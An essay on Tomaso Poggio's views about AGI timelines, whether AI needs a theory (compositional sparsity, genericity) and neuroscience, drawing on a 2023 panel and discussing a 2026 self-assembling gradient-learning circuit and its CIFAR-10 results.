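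Definitions explain part of the gap between these dates and Poggio's, but not most of it. Hassabis's standard is about as demanding as Poggio's, and he agrees with Poggio that language models lacked something in 2023. They differ over how quickly researchers can supply it. Recent experience favours Hassabis, because language models have improved faster than Poggio says he expected. Neither of Poggio's reasons for his figure of 40 years is strong, because the driving analogy covers only some kinds of work and the wager isn't evidence about dates. Hassabis and Legg could still be wrong, as the people at Uber were, but their forecasts can be checked much sooner. Legg's date is 2028 and Hassabis's is about 2030, some 35 years before Poggio's.

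## Why he thinks theory and neuroscience are needed

The forecasts differ so much partly because nobody can fully explain why language models work as well as they do. Poggio compares this to the early history of electricity. In 1800 Alessandro Volta built the first battery, which gave scientists a steady current to study in place of sparks and lightning. Electrochemistry, motors, generators and the telegraph followed within a few decades, although nobody really knew what electricity was. James Clerk Maxwell supplied the theory in 1864, and Poggio told Brain Inspired that radio, television and radar depended on it. Poggio and Gabrieli place today's AI at a stage between Volta's battery and Maxwell's theory.

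Poggio says the comparison is a metaphor "not to be taken too literally". Ohm, Ampère and Faraday also found useful laws well before Maxwell. AI's scaling laws may be of this kind, since they predict a model's error without explaining it. Maxwell achieved more because his equations implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through empty space. Heinrich Hertz produced such waves more than 20 years later. A theory of AI that only explained what engineers had already built would achieve less than Maxwell's theory did.

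Poggio expects a theory of intelligence to consist of principles like those of molecular biology, such as the double helix, which explains how living things copy genetic information. He is "almost sure it will not be four equations". He hopes researchers will find such principles for the brain, but in *Quest*, a talk he gave weeks before ChatGPT came out, he said they might never do so (Poggio, 2022). He still warned against building models without looking for principles. Someone who copies a bird may build a small machine that flies without knowing why it does, while someone who learns aerodynamics can also design an aeroplane.

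### Compositional sparsity

His main candidate for such a principle is compositional sparsity. In the 2022 talk he called it a conjecture about the world and said he didn't know whether it would prove true or useful.

Suppose a machine has to learn a function of eight inputs to within 10 per cent. The crudest method is to divide each input into ten steps and store an answer for every combination, which takes 10⁸, or 100 million, numbers. But the function may have a simpler structure, like this one:

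((x₁x₂)(x₃x₄))((x₅x₆)(x₇x₈))

Four small functions each combine two inputs, two more combine those results, and a last one gives the answer. Each of the seven has only two inputs, so it needs about 10² numbers, and the whole tree needs about 700.

This count ignores constants and the way errors build up from one level to the next. It also ignores smoothness, which reduces the number because a smooth function changes little between neighbouring points. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, gives the usual formula for the number of parameters N that a general function of n inputs needs for an error of ε:

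N ∝ ε^(−n/s)

Here s measures the function's smoothness. For an image of 1,000 pixels, with an error of 0.1 and s = 1, N is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Doubling s reduces N to about 10⁵⁰⁰, which is still far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ protons in the universe. If the function is a composition of small functions with k inputs each, the exponent becomes k/s, which doesn't grow with the number of pixels.

Poggio told Brain Inspired that "sparse" means fewer than about 40 inputs that are each 0 or 1, or about 14 inputs of other kinds. A table of every possible combination of inputs would have about 10¹² entries in the first case and, with ten values per input, 10¹⁴ in the second. His limit therefore seems to be roughly what present computers can handle.

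This gave him the answer to his old puzzle about why the visual cortex has many layers. A shallow network has to handle all eight inputs at once, while a deep one can give each level of the tree its own layer. This also suggests why convolutional networks, which process small patches of an image, do so well. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), which Poggio co-wrote, argues that the small patches matter more than applying the same filter everywhere.

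They also proved Poggio and Fraser's conjecture that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute it grows no faster than some power of the input's size. Poggio (2025) gives a version of the proof in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, which lists GPT-5 as his co-author. A Turing machine works in tiny steps, each depending on its current internal state and a few symbols on its tape. One can write each step as a small function and connect the functions in the order the machine performs the steps. An efficient program takes a manageable number of steps, so it needs a manageable number of functions, and a few artificial neurons can replace each one.

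Computer scientists have long known how to turn programs into circuits, so this part of the proof is standard. Poggio's contribution is to connect it with what deep networks can represent.

The theorem may also explain why next-word training helps. Danhofer and colleagues show that examples of every small function are enough to learn the whole, and Poggio thinks predicting the next word is usually like learning one of these small functions. Written explanations often contain the intermediate steps. Danhofer and colleagues cite a study in which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found separate internal signals for "Texas" and "capital" before the model answered "Austin".

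But the guarantee holds only if the data include the steps, and a lot of writing leaves them out. A chess report, for example, gives the moves but omits most of the alternatives the players considered. Poggio's explanation is plausible for worked mathematics, but it doesn't show that ordinary text contains enough steps for everything a model learns.

### Genericity

A network might be able to represent a function but never learn it in training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small changes that reduce the error, so it needs some indication of which changes will do that. Genericity is Poggio's conjecture that the functions worth learning provide this indication.

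Suppose three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the answer is x₁x₂x₃, no single input helps to predict it, because the effect of changing one depends entirely on the other two. If the answer is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the first input does help, so a network can learn that part first and build on it. Mathematicians call the second kind of function a staircase function, and Danhofer and colleagues cite a proof that specialised deep networks can learn such functions efficiently.

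Poggio and Gabrieli define a generic function as one whose general character doesn't depend on where its inputs have their zero point. The product x₁x₂ has no simple term in x₁ or x₂ alone. But moving both inputs by an amount a gives

(x₁ + a)(x₂ + a) = x₁x₂ + ax₁ + ax₂ + a²

and now it has two. The simple terms were missing only because of a special choice of zero, and the conjecture is that real problems rarely depend on such coincidences.

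Poggio and Gabrieli admit that genericity is "less established" than compositional sparsity. The idea could also become circular if the only evidence that a function is generic is that a network learned it. Researchers could avoid this by measuring the simple terms in many real tasks before training and checking whether those measurements predict which tasks networks learn easily.

### How much the theorem explains

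Poggio needs something like genericity because a sparse form doesn't guarantee that a function can be learned from examples. An encryption function, for instance, has a sparse form because a computer can encrypt a message quickly, but a good code is designed so that nobody can work it out from examples. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn all functions of this kind. They conclude that compositional sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning.

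In *A Perspective*, Poggio is more optimistic and lists easier training among the benefits, because the number of parameters stays manageable. An encryption function also needs only a manageable number, so parameter count can't be the whole reason. The claim holds only if the training data reveal the small steps, a condition he adds later in the paper.

The sparse form isn't unique either. A program can add eight numbers in pairs, which takes three rounds, or one after another, which takes seven. Poggio told Brain Inspired that any function has many such decompositions, the most extreme of which breaks it down into the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. Researchers don't yet know which one a trained network finds, so they can't use the theorem to predict what they will see inside a model.

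A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers everything that runs efficiently on a computer, so ChatGPT and a bad chess program both have a sparse form. The theorem helps explain why depth is useful, but it isn't enough by itself to distinguish a good deep design from a bad one.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, treat compositional sparsity as one of several assumptions a forecaster might make, and say the choice should depend on the application. This can be consistent with a theorem that makes the property almost universal, because the theorem only keeps the number of parts in a function's sparse form from growing exponentially. The function could still have millions of parts, which is little help to a doctor with a few hundred patient records.

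Another common explanation is that real data lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the data seem to have. Photographs of one face turning from left to right each contain thousands of pixels but differ mainly in the angle of the face. Poggio told Brain Inspired that the two explanations are more or less equivalent, though he hadn't done the mathematics. Danhofer and colleagues list manifolds as an alternative view and mention work suggesting that a full explanation may need both.

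Poggio makes one testable prediction, that engineers should be able to remove most of the connections in a transformer's feed-forward networks with little loss of accuracy. The number they have to keep should depend on how many inputs each small function needs, not on the network's width. He says some researchers have removed up to 99 per cent. But the theorem guarantees only that a sparse network exists, and training may find a dense one that does the same job. So if accuracy fell sharply, that would be evidence against his account of what training finds, but not against the theorem.

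He doesn't know whether compositional sparsity holds for the whole brain. He guesses that language and mathematics have this structure, but that emotions, drives and the regulation of the body may not.

### Does AI need a theory?

At the 2023 panel, Sutskever said that neural networks were too complex for a theory as precise as those of physics. Perona doubted that theorists could keep up. He estimated that about 50,000 very smart people were trying things out, and said nobody could beat that "by pushing equations", according to the CBMM transcript. He advised theorists to choose their targets carefully, and said their main success so far was understanding overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely.

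Neither was against theory as such. Sutskever called looser theory "obviously useful" and pointed to work on how to scale a network's parameters and keep its internal signals in a workable range. Poggio had said on the same panel that a theory needn't be as precise as Maxwell's, so he and Sutskever were closer than they may appear. The main difference is that Sutskever's examples help engineers train the next network, while Poggio wants principles that apply to brains as well.

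Hassabis said that nobody had a theory of where the models' new abilities come from, and that better theory would help researchers design tests and predict when an ability might appear. Siegel thought theory was worth having even if it never improved AI, because people want to understand their own minds just as they want to understand the stars. That is a good reason to study intelligence, though it doesn't show that engineers will need the results.

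The title of a video by Poggio (2023), *Theory Is Key To Make Better AI*, sounds certain, but in January 2026 he told Brain Inspired that he hopes theory is needed and has no good argument that it will matter for AI as it did for electricity. Instead, he makes a wager like his one about superintelligence. The wager can justify paying some people to do theory, since they cost little compared with data centres.

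He also admits that language models or their successors may develop the theory themselves, and that people may be unable to understand it. The paper with GPT-5 as co-author shows that a model can already take part in such work. If machines find the theory, Poggio could still be right that AI has principles, even though he was wrong about who would discover them.

So far, his theory has mostly explained success after the fact. Deep networks won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and the main papers on why depth helps came several years later. He still lacks an equivalent of Hertz's waves in his own analogy, though the pruning prediction could become a small one.

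### Does AI still need the brain?

Poggio thinks neuroscientists need a theory of deep learning even if engineers don't. He thinks calling the brain a transformer makes no sense, but the brain might use the same principles in a completely different form. He also hopes that ideas from the brain will be useful in AI.

In the 2022 talk, Poggio said that CBMM began as a bet that understanding the brain would lead to better AI. He expected some of the next breakthroughs to come from neuroscience because deep learning and reinforcement learning, the methods AlphaGo and Mobileye's driving systems relied on, had roots there. He conceded that the successes of the previous four years, including transformers, had not come directly from neuroscience.

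He still bet on neuroscience, partly for an investor's reasons. Companies were spending many billions on engineering, so he thought someone with only one billion would do better in a field they neglected. Neuroscience might also offer a way forward if engineering stopped making progress. But a field may be neglected for good reason. Poggio also avoided backpropagation for years because he doubted that the brain could use it, which suggests that relying on neuroscience can mislead.

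For 50 years Hinton had thought that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but by the 2023 panel he no longer really believed it. Digital models can run as many identical copies, and they store far more knowledge per connection than the brain does. He now suspected that they were a better form of intelligence, one that uses too much energy to have evolved.

Hassabis thought neuroscience could still offer ideas about memory, but that "perhaps the peak of that has passed". He was more interested in its methods of analysis. Neuroscientists know how to investigate a complicated system that nobody designed to be understood, and he wanted about 100 times more research of this kind on AI models. He named Chris Olah's work at the AI company Anthropic on what goes on inside these models as a good example. Sutskever thought the brain might hold one, two or three more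 big ideas, but that telling them from biological details that don't matter took great skill.

Poggio said that the most valuable discovery would be how the brain learns. If the brain doesn't use backpropagation, its method might be useful to AI. Hinton, too, said that his one question for a future "GPT-20" would be whether the brain uses some form of backpropagation. He had always thought it must, but now suspected that it did "something dumber".

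Three years later, others still hoped for such an exchange. In *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, Sussillo (2026), a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, discusses how the two fields have drifted apart. The Transmitter, which interviewed him in October 2026, wrote in a caption that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still provide insights for AI in the long term.

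### A circuit that assembles itself

In the same month, Poggio's group published its own proposal for how the brain might learn. Backpropagation is difficult to reconcile with biology, even for a single connection. If one neuron feeds another with a strength of 0.8, backpropagation sends the second neuron's error back to the first, multiplied by the same 0.8. A biological synapse mainly carries signals one way, so the error would have to return by a different route, and there is no obvious reason why that route should also have a strength of 0.8.

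In 2016 other researchers showed that a network can learn even if the return connections have fixed, random strengths, a method they called feedback alignment. But feedback alignment still needs someone to pair each neuron on the way up with one on the way down. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024) set out to remove this requirement in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*. Poggio is the last author, and the journal PNAS published the final version on 9 October 2026. Liao explained the aim to Michalowski (2026), in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*: "The brain doesn't have an external designer or architect."

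Their circuit has one stream of neurons that carries information about an image upwards and another that carries errors downwards. Connections run within each stream and across between them in both directions. All four sets start random and all can change. The cross-connections don't make neurons fire, and only deliver signals that tell other connections how to change. Each connection follows roughly the same local rule:

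change = learning rate × (signal at the receiving neuron) × (activity of the sending neuron) − decay

For the upward connections, the signal at the receiving neuron comes from the error stream, so a connection grows when its sender was active and the error stream indicates that the receiver should be more active. The decay term weakens unused connections.

Liao and colleagues proved that the two sets of cross-connections come to match if they learn at the same speed. The mismatch shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step, so with a decay of 0.1 per cent it would halve about every 700 steps. They also proved that the circuit approximates a form of gradient descent when the upward and downward routes stay closely matched. They did not prove that these routes will match, though they usually did in successful runs.

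The team tested the circuit on seven sets of small images. On CIFAR-10 it got 51.9 per cent right, compared with 50.4 for ordinary backpropagation and 47.9 for feedback alignment. It beat backpropagation on six of the seven sets and trailed by 0.05 percentage points on the other. When only the upward connections could learn, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 40 per cent, no better than a simple linear model. The circuit did best when the downward stream had about five to eight times as many parameters as the upward one. Feedback connections also greatly outnumber forward ones in parts of the visual system.

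These are good results for a model of the brain, but the networks were small and the baseline was low. Even the small vision transformers in Poggio's associative-memory experiment scored about 75 per cent on CIFAR-10. The team chose the best of 64 combinations of learning rates, and the connections that deliver error signals to the upward stream usually had to learn about four times as fast as the upward connections. The proof about the cross-connections requires both sets to learn at the same speed, so it may not cover the networks with the best scores.

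In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, a commentary on the study, Huh (2026) points out that small errors build up as feedback passes through more layers, and deeper versions can become unstable. The downward stream also ignores whether a neuron in the upward stream is active, which may matter more in harder tasks than in these image tests.

Nobody has yet found this circuit in a brain. Huh notes that researchers have not directly identified cortical connections that carry teaching signals without helping to make neurons fire. The model also finishes processing a still image before it sends back the errors, while a real brain receives a continuous stream of sights and sounds. A 2026 experiment found teaching signals in the outer branches of cortical neurons, and disturbing signals there disrupted learning. Liao and colleagues call this compatible with their model, but other models of learning with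 feedback could predict it too. A more specific test would check whether all four sets of connections start out random and change with learning, since feedback alignment requires only the upward ones to change.

Poggio told Brain Inspired in January that the model had "a fighting chance" and that experiments would have to decide whether it was right. If they confirm it, neuroscience will gain an explanation of how brains could learn without a designer. AI may gain less, because the circuit approximates the gradient descent that engineers already use.
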